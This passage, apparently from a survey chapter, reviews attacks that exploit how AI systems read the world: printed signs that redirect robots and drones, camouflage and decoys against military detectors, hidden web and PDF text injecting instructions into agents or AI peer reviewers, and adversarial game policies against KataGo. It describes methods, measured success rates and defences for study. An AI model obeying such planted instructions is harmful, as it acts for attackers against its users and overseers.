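In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) searched for effective wording for signs, then for effective colours and placement. They put a small robotic car behind an obstacle, where it should have stopped, and added a printed sign telling it to go on. With GPT-4o choosing the action, the share of "proceed" decisions rose from 4% to 88% with the sign on the obstacle and 93% with it nearby. With InternVL, a public model, the share rose from 17% to 54% and 42% respectively. These figures come from photographs the researchers took in varying light and positions,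 so they measure commands, not collisions. In a flight simulator, a sign declaring a debris-covered roof safe led a drone to choose it for landing in 92% of runs, whereas without the sign the drone always chose the clear roof.

Wording mattered more than appearance. In the landing task with GPT-4o, signs with poorly chosen words in well-chosen colours succeeded 6% of the time, compared with 26% for well-chosen words in plain colours and 73% when both were well chosen. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked, so people nearby may be unable to read the instruction.

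In *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) tested notes left on a table where a robot arm was meant to sort fruit and vegetables into baskets. They gave three models photographs of the table and asked for a plan, but no robot carried it out. Across 20 different notes, the plan matched the attacker's aim in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B. Notes that looked like ordinary labels never worked. Notes written as if they came from an operator, the system or a safety authority worked in 57% to 80% of trials with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. A friendly note with no instruction had no effect.

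In 99.9% of the successful attacks, the model's stated reasoning mentioned the note. The model read the same words a person would and treated them as authoritative. Whether this counts as a difference between human and machine perception depends on the note. A driver would not steer into an obstacle just because a sign on it said to proceed, but a human sorter might well obey an official-looking notice that a basket was out of use. The most successful notes were like the basket notice, and the researchers didn't test them on people, so some of them may be ordinary lies that would fool a person too.

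Simple defences worked well against these notes. Telling the model to ignore text in the scene cut successful attacks by 75% to 100%, depending on the model, and having it check the plan in a separate step cut them by 85% to 100%. Covering all text before the picture reached the model stopped every attack. However, a robot working in a pharmacy needs to be able to read, and Burbano and colleagues point out that self-driving cars need to understand signs held by roadworkers. They argue that the machine should judge whether an instruction is appropriate to its situation and task.

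### Striped trucks

Pictures that appeared in June 2026 showed Russian military trucks in occupied Ukraine painted with bold black and white stripes. At the time, Ukraine was attacking supply vehicles up to 200 kilometres behind the front, partly with the US-made Hornet drone, which reportedly uses AI to flag possible targets. The stripes resemble the dazzle paint of the First World War, which made it harder for submarine crews to judge a ship's speed and heading.

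In RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks*, Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, gives the usual explanation that the paint puts the trucks "out of distribution", meaning they no longer look like the pictures the detector learned from. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's Royal Military Academy adds that designers keep military detectors narrow because a system that looks for military buses should not generalise to school buses. A narrow detector is more likely to miss a truck in unfamiliar paint.

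The explanation is plausible, but no one has published measurements of how often any detector misses a striped truck. Ukrainian analysts quoted in UNIAN's *Камуфляж "под зебру" может обмануть украинские дроны* say the idea makes almost no sense against machine vision, because dazzle paint was meant to mislead optical rangefinders aimed at large, distant ships. They offer no measurements either, and the paint could still confuse a detector for a different reason.

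Other objections concern thermal cameras and human operators. Analysts cited in Business Standard's *Russia's plan to 'dazzle' AI drones, algorithms to protect ground systems* note that paint may do little against thermal cameras and could make trucks easier for people to spot. Infobae's *Cómo esconderse de los drones asesinos* (2026), a translation from The Economist, reports that people still fly most combat drones remotely. A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian defence-technology initiative, told RFE/RL that a human always authorises a strike. If so, the stripes can help only by stopping the software from flagging or tracking the truck. Brave1 also says Ukraine is adapting faster than Russia, but has published nothing that would let outsiders check this.

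A useful test would compare how well a detector finds the same trucks with and without stripes, at the distances from which drones search. Finding a vehicle and identifying its type are different tasks. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) uses photographs of real military vehicles under more ordinary camouflage, such as foliage and netting. The vehicles generally remain clearly visible, and the main difficulty is telling similar types apart. Stripes might likewise make a detector name the wrong vehicle while still drawing a box around it, which would do little to help the driver if the drone attacks any vehicle it finds.

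### Computed camouflage and decoys

A crew can paint stripes without knowing anything about the enemy's software, but can't predict how the stripes will affect it. A computed pattern is designed to produce a particular error, but designing one requires the target model or a good substitute. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) says that many computed patterns also stand out, look unlike established camouflage and use colours that are hard to reproduce in paint or cloth. It proposes patches of colour from a limited palette, which are closer to ordinary military designs.

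Civilian versions are already on sale or close to it. In August 2026 Bill Swearingen, a cybersecurity specialist, showed a Toyota Yaris in a wrap with a computer-generated pattern at the Def Con hacking conference. Swearingen says the patterns defeated 11 open-source surveillance algorithms, according to Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms*. Jalopnik infers that they also fool commercial number-plate cameras. Attacks built on public models rarely worked on production cars, so that inference needs evidence from the cameras themselves.

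Decoys, by contrast, show something false. Besides the bomber silhouettes at Engels-2, Russia has painted outlines of submarines on its bases, apparently to draw missiles onto empty concrete. A decoy relies on a perception gap only if it wouldn't fool a person, as with an outline that no one would take for a submarine. That excludes a full-size inflatable launcher that also fools human analysts. Decoys may have an advantage against systems that remember what they detect because, like a fake road sign, they need to fool the system only once. Nobody has published comparable tests of military systems.

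### How practical is it for an army?

In the RAND report *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues concluded that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic work implies. They attached printed patches to a Jeep and filmed it from a drone at heights of up to 400 feet. They gave the attacker full knowledge of the three detection models. In digital tests, the patches reduced detection almost to zero. On the real Jeep, they disrupted detection at low altitude but stopped working above about 100 feet, where the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. For surveillance aircraft much farther away, the researchers estimated that a patch would need to be at least the size of a football field.

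They also calculated that if a patch on a moving vehicle worked on 99% of frames in a video running at 30 frames a second, the system would still recognise the vehicle about every 3.3 seconds. This assumes the patch's failures are evenly spaced. Neighbouring frames look alike, so the failures may come in clusters with longer gaps between them.

Radar gave a similar result for a different reason. In simulation, metal reflectors placed on vehicles cut a detector's score for finding and identifying them from 57% to 32%. Retraining the detector on images that included reflectors restored the score to 56%, and the bright spots would still attract an analyst's attention. Zhang and colleagues recommend combining several types of sensor and image scale, and note that an enemy often has cheaper ways to hide. They left decoys for future work. Their scenario also differs from that of a small attack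 drone closing in on a truck, where the drone's camera will eventually resolve even a modest pattern.

Chinese military writers treat the enemy's AI as a target. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* reports that PLA Daily, the army's newspaper, has described a plan to attack data, algorithms and computing power together. The attack on data would use coatings and emitters to give one vehicle the radar, heat and visual signatures of another and imitate its engine vibration. Chinese firms advertise products of this kind, including inflatable radar vehicles with moving parts and camouflage against several kinds of sensor.

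The most striking evidence of success comes from an exercise at the Zhurihe training grounds. One side, using AI-assisted targeting, fired on decoy guns, revealed its own positions and lost more than half its firing units. This account comes from the winning commander and doesn't separate the software's errors from those of the officers using it. The advertisements and the doctrine show what China's army wants to do, but don't give figures for how often a detector mistakes one vehicle for another. The United States has looked for similar methods. *Techniques to Camouflage and Deceive AI/ML or Autonomous Systems on the Battlefield* (Piner and Motes, 2021), written in response to a request to a US defence information centre, lists methods including near-infrared light, reflectors, masking and specially designed images.

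## How can a page or document tell an agent something its human reader does not see?

A person and an agent that open the same web page or PDF may receive different words, whereas a driver and a car's camera look at the same road sign even if they interpret it differently. Software turns the file into an image for the person and often into plain text for the model, and some words appear only in the extracted text.

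### Two routes out of one file

Suppose a café's web page lists tea at £2, coffee at £3 and scones at £2.50. The page's code also contains a fourth line, "Scones are free on Tuesdays", in white letters on a white background. The browser renders the page, drawing it with the fonts, colours and positions given in the code, and a customer sees only the three prices. A program that extracts the text ignores colour and copies all four lines. If the customer asks an agent that reads the extracted text what a scone costs on a Tuesday, the agent may answer that it is free, and the customer will see nothing on the page that explains the answer.

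What an agent receives depends on how its makers connected it to the browser. In *WASP*, a test of attacks on web agents, Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) gave some agents a screenshot, some an accessibility tree, and some both. An accessibility tree is a structured text summary of a page's headings, links and buttons, which browsers also supply to blind people's screen readers. The white line would normally appear in the tree but not in the screenshot. An agent that reads the page's raw code would also get the comments that programmers leave for one another, which neither of the other formats includes.

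PDFs also separate what a person sees from what software reads. The file stores a code for each character and a font that supplies the shape to draw. The viewer shows the shapes, while text extraction collects the codes, whatever the text's colour or size. Scott Schlegel, a Louisiana judge quoted by Techdirt, warns that an AI assistant summarising a legal brief reads the whole text layer, including anything a judge can't see.

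The conversion can also lose text that people do see. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) tested AI reviewing systems by hiding instructions at the end of papers' conclusions. One system, LLM-Review, usually cut off the conclusion because the paper was too long for its model, so the hidden instructions could be lost with it. The researchers had to add them directly to the model's input.

### Ways of planting the content

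*AI Agent Traps* (Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) classifies content designed to mislead or exploit agents. Four of its categories concern what the agent takes in: hidden page text, content served only to agents, data concealed in media, and text masked by formatting.

The simplest way is to hide text in the page. An attacker can match the text's colour to the background, position it beyond the edge of the screen, or put it in code comments or in labels meant for screen readers.

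A website can also send agents a different page from the one it sends people, a practice called cloaking. *A Whole New World* (Zychlinski, 2025) describes how a server can tell visitors apart by what their browser declares about itself, by their internet address, or by whether they run the page's scripts. The agent's copy can look identical to the human's but contain extra instructions. In the café example, the customer could search every line of their copy without finding the free scones. Criminals have long used cloaking to send a harmless page to security scanners and a harmful one to people. The paper shows that sites can use cloaking on agents, but doesn't measure how many do.

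Data can be concealed in media in two ways. Steganography replaces the least important bits of a picture's colour values with a message. Changing a red value from 120 to 121, for instance, flips its last binary digit from 0 to 1, and a few thousand such digits can encode a paragraph. The agent gets the message only if a program extracts those digits. The other method uses computed perturbations, like those in the altered pictures that made agents type commands, which affect the model directly without any decoding.

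Text masked by formatting relies on the difference between a file's source and its rendered form. A link, for example, consists of an address and the words a reader clicks on. A security filter may check the address for malware and ignore the words, which then reach the model. A person can often see the words that the filter misses. Franklin and colleagues accept that the evidence for this category is limited. Their main example, white or tiny text in scientific papers, could equally count as hidden page text.

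An altered font creates a less obvious mismatch by displaying one character as another. If a font draws the shape "3" for the character "8", the customer sees coffee at £3 while the agent receives £8. Franklin and colleagues cite 2025 work by Xiong and others that used such fonts to hide whole instructions in web pages. Lookalike characters can create a mismatch without a special font. The Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а" look the same in most typefaces, but computers store them as different numbers, 97 and 1072, so a program that searches for a word spelled with one will miss the word spelled with the other.

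### From reading to acting

Content that reaches a model may not affect the model's behaviour. Franklin and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Verma and Yadav, who put instructions into the code of 280 web pages and asked models to summarise the pages. The instructions changed 15% to 29% of the summaries, depending on the model. A changed summary can mislead its reader, but is much less serious than a stolen password.

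Evtimov and colleagues measured both stages. They used existing copies of Reddit and the software site GitLab, where the attacker could only post as an ordinary user. The attacker had 21 goals, such as deleting the user's project or replacing the user's email address. Testing each goal with two harmless user tasks and two forms of attack gave 84 cases per agent. A language model judged whether the agent had left its task, and a program checked whether the attacker had achieved the goal.

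| Model | Page received as | Agent diverted | Attacker's goal completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | Accessibility tree | 34.5% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4o | Accessibility tree | 32.1% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4o | Tree and screenshot | 42.9% | 3.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 v2 | Screenshot | 58.3% | 6.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Screenshot | 53.6% | 3.6% |
| o1 | Accessibility tree | 85.7% | 16.7% |

*WASP* is often quoted only for its 86% figure, the share of cases in which o1 began to follow the attacker's instructions. o1 completed the attacker's goal in 14 of 84 cases. Most of the goals took several steps, and the hijacked agents clicked on the wrong things or returned to the user's task. Evtimov and colleagues call this "security through incompetence". It is poor protection because it weakens as agents improve, and all of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

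The attacker's posts were also in plain view, so most of these figures are little help in judging the effect of hiding an instruction. One form of the attack did hide it, in the address of a link that appeared in the post as only a few words. This form diverted Claude Sonnet 3.5 in 85.7% of cases, compared with 31.0% when the post stated the instruction openly, but the agent completed the attacker's goal slightly less often (4.8% of cases, compared with 7.1%). Evtimov and colleagues suggest that a screenshot may not show all of a long address, so the agent followed the link without receiving the rest of the instruction. The two forms also used different wording, which may explain some of the difference.

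### Use in the wild

In July 2026 the security company Zscaler described two live campaigns in which attackers hid instructions off-screen or in metadata, the data that describes a page to search engines and other programs. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the attackers first pushed their pages up the search rankings so that agents would find them. One page posed as documentation for a programming library. In its hidden text, the attacker claimed that a coding agent had to buy a $3 licence key to fix an error, and the money went to the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet. The other page imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and included hidden instructions to treat the copy as the authoritative site.

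Zscaler tested its own agent on both sites, using 26 different models. Four models made the payment. Two others, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated the false DeBank as legitimate, but neither did so when the agent also had the real site for comparison. The tests ran in Zscaler's sandbox, so they don't show how many real users lost money. The payment page also targeted human developers, so part of that campaign was an ordinary scam.

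Many of the other known cases involve people trying to influence a decision about themselves. Search Engine Journal's *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years* cites a May 2026 study of 196,682 résumés, in which about 1%, or roughly 2,000, contained hidden instructions. That figure doesn't show how many of these applicants won interviews. The article also reports that Microsoft found 31 companies hiding instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons so that a reader's assistant would remember the company favourably.

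In July 2026 a man suing a surgery practice in Connecticut filed a motion with three-point white text scattered through it, instructing any AI model processing the document to make its output agree with the filing. The court sanctioned him, and Techdirt reports that he responded by hiding more text. A hidden instruction can also draw attention to the person who planted it. Techdirt reports that when lawyers tested similar tricks, some models pointed out the hidden text, though others did not.

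### Papers written for AI reviewers

The best-documented cases are in scientific papers. Some researchers who review papers for journals and conferences paste them into a chatbot instead of reading them. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, examined 18 manuscripts posted online with hidden instructions for such chatbots. Some of the instructions were blunt demands for a positive review, while others looked like detailed assessment criteria.

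One author defended the hidden text as a honeypot to expose lazy reviewers. Lin rejected this because the instructions consistently favoured the authors. Someone who only wanted to catch AI use could have asked the model to refuse the review.

Retraction Watch's *Give this paper a good review* (2026) reported in November that hidden prompts meant to sway AI peer review had appeared in published papers. The same month, Tomorrow's Publisher's *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (2026) described a paper that Taylor & Francis retracted after its five authors confirmed they had inserted concealed instructions.

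In experiments, chatbots often follow instructions hidden in papers. Torrielli, Locci and colleagues (2026), in *How to get your paper accepted by an AI reviewer*, ran 5,600 trials on conference papers from before November 2022, when capable chatbots were not yet widely available. ChatGPT followed the instructions in 78% of trials and Gemini in 86%. Instructions near the start of a paper had more influence than later ones.

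It is harder to establish whether obeying a hidden prompt changes a model's verdict on a paper. Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, found that simple hidden prompts raised acceptance scores to as much as 100%. But many of the models already recommended acceptance more than 95% of the time, so a hidden prompt could raise their acceptance rates by at most five percentage points. *Beyond Imitation* similarly reports that papers a conference had rejected scored above the borderline for acceptance, on average, before anyone altered them. The versions tested may have been better than the rejected ones, since authors often revise a paper before posting it online.

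### Hidden lines that catch people using AI

Organisers can use the same method against reviewers who break the rules, by hiding an instruction in the paper for a model to leave a mark in the review. The usual alternative is a detector that classifies reviews as human or machine-written by their writing style. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) cites a test of five such detectors on 50,156 reviews, in which they often misclassified reviews that people had written and then polished with AI as machine-written. At a large conference, even a low error rate would mean hundreds of false accusations.

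Torrielli and colleagues tested several of these "integrity probes" alongside the attacks. One made the chatbot refuse to write the review. Another made it replace some Latin letters in the review with Cyrillic lookalikes, which a program could later find. A third directed the reviewer to a web address that alerted the organisers when someone visited it. According to Search Engine Journal's description of the version published in July 2026, the researchers used 100 papers, two chatbots, five families of hidden instruction and three positions in the document, with five runs of each.

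The watermark identified AI-written text with 87% to 97% accuracy, according to Assodigitale's *Università di Torino*. Accuracy combines missed cases with false alarms, and the false alarms matter more here. If a test with 97% accuracy wrongly flagged 3% of honest reviews, a conference with 10,000 honest reviews would accuse 300 people.

The machine-learning conference ICML used a stricter design in 2026. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, explain that the organisers drew two phrases at random for each paper from a dictionary of 170,000. They then hid an instruction in the PDF to include both phrases in the review. An honest reviewer might use some of the dictionary's phrases by coincidence, but would have to use the two drawn for that paper. If a review happens to contain ten phrases from the dictionary, the chance that both of the chosen ones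 are among them is about

(10 / 170,000)²,

or roughly 1 in 300 million. The organisers put the chance of even one such false alarm among all the reviews they checked at 0.0001. Someone also read each flagged review, in case the reviewer had merely pointed out the hidden text.

The probes flagged 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use AI. ICML deleted those reviews and rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 of those reviewers. The true number of violations was probably higher. In advance tests, most models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time, and a reviewer could remove the phrases or rewrite the text. The method was also public knowledge for almost the whole review period. Agarwal and colleagues accept that it may catch only the most careless cases.

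Other marks are designed to be harder to remove. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) reports that invented citations appeared in 98.6% of the AI-written reviews in one set of tests and often survived a single round of paraphrasing. *SemTrace* (2026) uses invisible text on a PDF's last page to spread a code over 12 positions in the review, and can still score the review if eight of them survive.

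False alarms can occur even when coincidences are rare. When the NeurIPS conference hid similar instructions in its papers in 2026, some honest reviewers found them and blamed the authors. According to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), the computer scientist Sören Auer saw the text after converting a PDF to a Word document, and at first rejected the paper. Auer withdrew the objection after finding the same thing in a second paper. The organisers asked reviewers who noticed the text not to penalise the papers. Auer argued that such traps treat reviewers as suspects, while Nihar Shah, who led the ICML effort, said researchers there had overwhelmingly supported it.

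Some teachers hide a request for an irrelevant detail, such as a mention of bananas, in an assignment. They treat an essay that includes the detail as evidence that the student pasted the assignment into a chatbot. But a blind student's screen reader may read the request aloud like any other text, and the student may follow it in good faith.

### Is this a gap in perception?

People miss the café's fourth line because it never reaches their eyes, unlike a faint speckle on a photograph, which they see but overlook. They can recover the line by selecting the text or, as Auer did, by converting the file.

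The model reads the hidden words correctly. If it goes wrong, it does so because it treats text in a document as an order from its user or as a fact it can rely on. In an interview that Assodigitale summarises, the Turin team behind the integrity probes explained that models can't reliably separate the data they receive from the instructions they should follow. A human assistant who found the line "give a positive review only" in a manuscript would also read it correctly, but would know that the author had no authority to ask for it.

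Hidden text still counts as a perception gap, but hiding it mainly keeps the person from intervening. The agents in Evtimov and colleagues' tests followed posts that anyone could read. *Mind the Web* (2025) describes text injection as effective against agents that work from page code, screenshots or both. OpenAI had trained o1 to give the lowest priority to instructions in retrieved material, yet o1 was diverted more often than any other model in the table. A simple warning in GPT-4o's standing instructions was more effective, cutting diversions from 32.1% to 16.7%.

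A model that never obeyed commands in a document could still believe a false statement in it, such as "Scones are free on Tuesdays." An agent that ignored every statement on a page would be useless for looking up prices. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) describes attacks that use false data about the page itself. Software that reads a page for an agent typically numbers the links and buttons in order, so an attacker can predict the numbers and imitate the entries. This made three real agents, including Claude in Chrome, click where the attacker wanted. In the DeBank test, the genuine site corrected a false claim by giving the models something to check it against.

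### Comparing the rendered and extracted text

One defence is to extract a file's text, render the file as a picture, run text-recognition software on the picture, and compare the two results. The café's page has four lines of extracted text but only three in the picture, so the comparison reveals the scone offer. SCImago Lab's *When AI Peer Review Meets Hidden Prompts* recommends that publishers run tools to expose invisible text when authors submit a paper. A full comparison also catches altered fonts, because the picture contains "£3" where the extracted text has "£8".

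Much invisible text has legitimate uses, so a ban, though simpler than comparing hidden text with the visible page, would block useful content. A scanned PDF often carries an invisible copy of its words so that people can search it. A comparison can accept that copy because it matches the scan. Web pages are harder to check because they also contain useful text that doesn't match the visible page, such as closed menus and picture descriptions for blind users. A strict check would constantly flag this text by mistake, but loosening it would let attackers hide text of their own.

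Very small or faint type causes a different problem, because text-recognition software working from an enlarged picture may read three-point letters that a person would skip, and the two lists would then agree. The checker has to consider what people notice as well as what is on the page.

A site that uses cloaking may send a harmless version of a page to checking software that visits separately. The software therefore has to compare the copy the agent received with a rendering of that copy, or with what a person's browser received. The second comparison is unreliable for pages that change with every visit because of advertisements or personal recommendations. The check also misses patterns concealed in pictures and sound, because they contain no text to extract.

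Giving the agent only the rendered page removes most hidden text without having to compare what the agent reads with what a person sees. But in *WASP*, Claude worked from screenshots, and instructions posted in plain view still diverted it. Checking that the two versions match cannot detect a visible lie or command, so stopping one requires separate limits on what the agent believes and does.

The comparison also exposes hidden text regardless of who put it there. An honest reviewer can use it to remove an author's request for praise before asking a chatbot about the paper, but a reviewer who intends to break the rules can use it to delete the organisers' hidden phrases.

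## Can a game-playing agent be led into positions it misreads?

In a game, an opponent can deceive an agent by making legal moves that lead to a position the agent misjudges but a person would judge correctly. The opponent doesn't have to alter the agent's input, as an attacker does with hidden page text or altered pictures.

### Winning by lying down

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues demonstrated this with simulated robots in *Adversarial Policies* (2019). In one contest, a humanoid runner has to reach a finish line while another humanoid tries to block it. In others, a kicker faces a goalkeeper, or two wrestlers each try to stay standing. Each robot receives the positions, speeds and contact forces of its own joints, and the positions of its opponent's joints. The researchers attacked robots that had already learned by self-play, practising against copies or earlier versions of the players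 in training.

A policy is an agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation. The researchers kept the victim's policy *v* fixed and searched for an opponent's policy π that would maximise

P( π wins against *v* ).

This resembles the search for an adversarial picture, but the attacker adjusts its own behaviour instead of pixels. The attacker needed less than 3% as much training as its victims had received, and no access to their networks.

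An ordinary blocker stopped the runner in 47% of contests, while the adversarial blocker won 86% without standing up. It dropped to the ground in a contorted posture, and the runner fell over without being touched.

To test whether the posture worked through the runner's perception, the researchers replaced the blocker's joint positions in the runner's input with fixed values from a typical start. The runner could no longer detect what the blocker was doing, and it beat the adversary 99% of the time. Against an ordinary blocker, the same change raised the runner's loss rate from 47% to 78%.

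The trick worked less well where the attacker had less freedom. A wrestler loses if it falls, so the adversarial wrestler knelt in the middle of the ring. It won 88% of bouts against one victim, but only 62% and 45% against two others, worse than ordinary opponents did. Retraining the runner against the adversarial blocker cut the blocker's wins from 87% to about 10%. A new adversary then won at least as often as the first, but by tripping the runner, which is closer to ordinary blocking.

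*Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends the method to attacks through a neutral agent in settings with more than two parties. The simulated robots moved clumsily, so their mistakes might have reflected only a lack of skill. The board game Go was a harder test because its best programs were far stronger than the best human players.

### A ring of stones

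In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19. Stones of the same colour connected along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. If the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group comes off the board. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

Sometimes a group forms a closed ring around a few enemy stones. The ring may look strong, but if the enemy also surrounds it from outside, it can run out of liberties like any other group. Its owner can usually save it by capturing the stones inside in time.

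In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then examines possible continuations. Researchers measure the search's depth in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines before each move. Wang and colleagues estimated that, at 4,096 visits, KataGo was much stronger than the best human players.

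The adversary began with a randomly initialised network and played against frozen copies of KataGo, learning only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. As its win rate rose, it moved from early, weak versions of KataGo to stronger ones, and then to opponents that used more search.

The first adversary exploited the scoring rules by getting KataGo to end the game with a pass when the official count favoured the adversary. The researchers then forbade KataGo to pass early and trained a second adversary. This one used rings of stones and beat KataGo both with and without the restriction. Its training took about 14% as much computing as KataGo's own.

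| KataGo's search per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer, so deeper search is not a practical defence.

A Go expert on the team described a typical game. The adversary opened badly, and KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before move 10. At move 20 the adversary began a small square group that looked lost by normal standards, and KataGo's stones gradually formed a ring around it. From move 74 the adversary slowly surrounded the ring from outside, and KataGo did not defend it. Simple moves would have saved the ring until move 189, when rescue became impossible. In games like this, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of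 the game, and often lowered the estimate only one move before the capture.

### Novices beat the adversary, and an expert copied it

The adversary plays poor Go, even though it beats KataGo, a program that beats professionals. A novice on the research team beat it by 36.5 points as Black and 65.5 as White. The researchers also put it on a public Go server for a month, where it played over 2,300 games and earned a novice's rank. It chose its moves as if its human opponents would play like KataGo, which may have put it at some disadvantage.

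The expert, Kellin Pelrine, studied the adversary's games and then used the method without a computer's help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo bot available on the server, and also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. The method also worked by hand against Leela Zero, another superhuman program. The adversary, still predicting KataGo's replies, won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against a third program, ELF OpenGo. A person could apply the method to an unfamiliar program more flexibly than the adversary that discovered it.

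### What KataGo gets wrong

The ring itself appears to trigger the misreading. In one position from a real game, Wang and colleagues changed the colour of a single stone, which broke the ring. The best moves stayed the same, no group's fate changed, and the score moved by at most one point. Yet many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards very differently, and a few parts of a late layer in the network also responded very differently.

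KataGo's creator, David Wu, suspects that the network passes information about liberties around a ring of stones without detecting when the information has returned to its starting point, and so counts the same liberties several times. If it counted a ring's four liberties three times, the ring would appear as safe as a group with twelve. Measurements inside the network are consistent with a special response to rings, but they don't confirm the repeated counting.

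Search corrects the mistake slowly because it relies on the same network. To decide which move *c* to examine next, KataGo picks the one with the highest value of

V(*c*) + α · π(*c*) · √(*N* − 1) / (1 + *n*(*c*)).

Here V(*c*) is the average estimate of the positions examined after move *c*, and π(*c*) is the network's initial preference for that move. *N* is the number of visits so far, *n*(*c*) is the number spent on *c*, and α is a constant. If the network evaluates the ring as safe, a move that saves it gets no higher a value than any other. When all V are equal, the visits divide roughly in proportion to π. A saving move with a preference of 0.1% then gets about 4 of 4,096 visits, and the search also has to find the opponent's correct replies.

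The adversary learned to exploit this. In a sample of games against KataGo with less search, KataGo's last chance to win came an average of 6.4 moves before the capture. When KataGo searched with 10 million visits, the average was 8.4 moves. The researchers also had KataGo search five positions from games it had lost, using a billion visits for each, and it still chose a losing move in all five.

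KataGo can fail to carry out a simple plan if the plan takes many moves. The researchers built a position by hand in which Black can always win simply by joining two black groups whenever White threatens to separate them. When KataGo played both sides, Black lost 40% of the games.

### Three attempts at a repair

In December 2022 Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's practice games from ring positions. By May 2023 the original adversary rarely won. Wang and colleagues then trained it further against the repaired program, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

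Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this repair and two other defences. One was a nine-round arms race in which KataGo learned to resist the latest adversary, which then learned to beat the new KataGo. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which scans for local patterns, with a vision transformer. Each defence held up well against the original adversary, but none withstood new or retrained ones. The last column gives the adversary's total training as a share of the defended program's.

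| Defended program | Attack | Visits per move | Won by the adversary | Relative computing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | New ring attack | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | New ring attack | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
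| After nine rounds | Ninth adversary's ring attack | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Separately trained ring attack | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

In the "gift" attack, which doesn't need a ring, KataGo plays a stone that lets the adversary capture two, as if it could then take one back. The rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. A person would not offer the stones. After Wu added examples of this attack and of the latest ring attack at the time to KataGo's training, the gift attack's success rate fell from 91% to zero and the ring attack's fell from 65% to 3%. The new ring attack in the table came after this training.

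The defences made attacks harder. The separately trained adversary won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The nine rounds also weakened the program, which lost 66% of its games against the undefended KataGo it had started from.

Tseng and colleagues also measured the programs against a human standard, under which a program fails if a person of ordinary skill, taking over at the right moment, would reliably avoid its losing mistake. All the defended programs failed. Against the ring attacks, the researchers judged that an amateur could almost always avoid the loss by capturing the stones inside the ring. People could also still exploit the defended programs. *Adversarial policies in Go*, a collection of the games, includes one from March 2024 in which Pelrine beat the December 2023 version of KataGo, which was playing without search.

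### Is the network's design to blame?

All the programs first known to be vulnerable probably used convolutional networks, so people suspected that convolution was the cause. A comment on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, a post about the original attack, compared retraining such a network to squeezing a balloon, because the weakness moves elsewhere. The vision transformer's losses are evidence that convolution is not the only cause. A later comment, on the post *Beyond the Board*, withdrew the convolution explanation and suggested that the newer attacks work by delaying the collapse until it is too far ahead for the network to foresee.

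Design may still affect how vulnerable a program is. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, compared a convolutional network with one that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. They trained both on human games and started 720 test games from positions that already contained rings. The convolutional network lost to the original adversary 70.4% of the time and the mixed one 23.9%. But they didn't train a new adversary against the mixed network, and new adversaries had defeated the other repairs.

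KataGo's developers released their own transformer networks in 2026. *Transformers are here*, a notice from AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports that the networks play better and misread complicated fights less often, but it gives no results for rings. No one seems to have published a test of these networks against an adversary trained to beat them.

With convolution largely ruled out as the sole cause, Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. A program that only meets opponents that play as it does has little incentive to explore unusual positions. It can settle on a way of judging groups that works in almost every game it plays but fails when a group forms a ring.

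### A gap in training or in perception?

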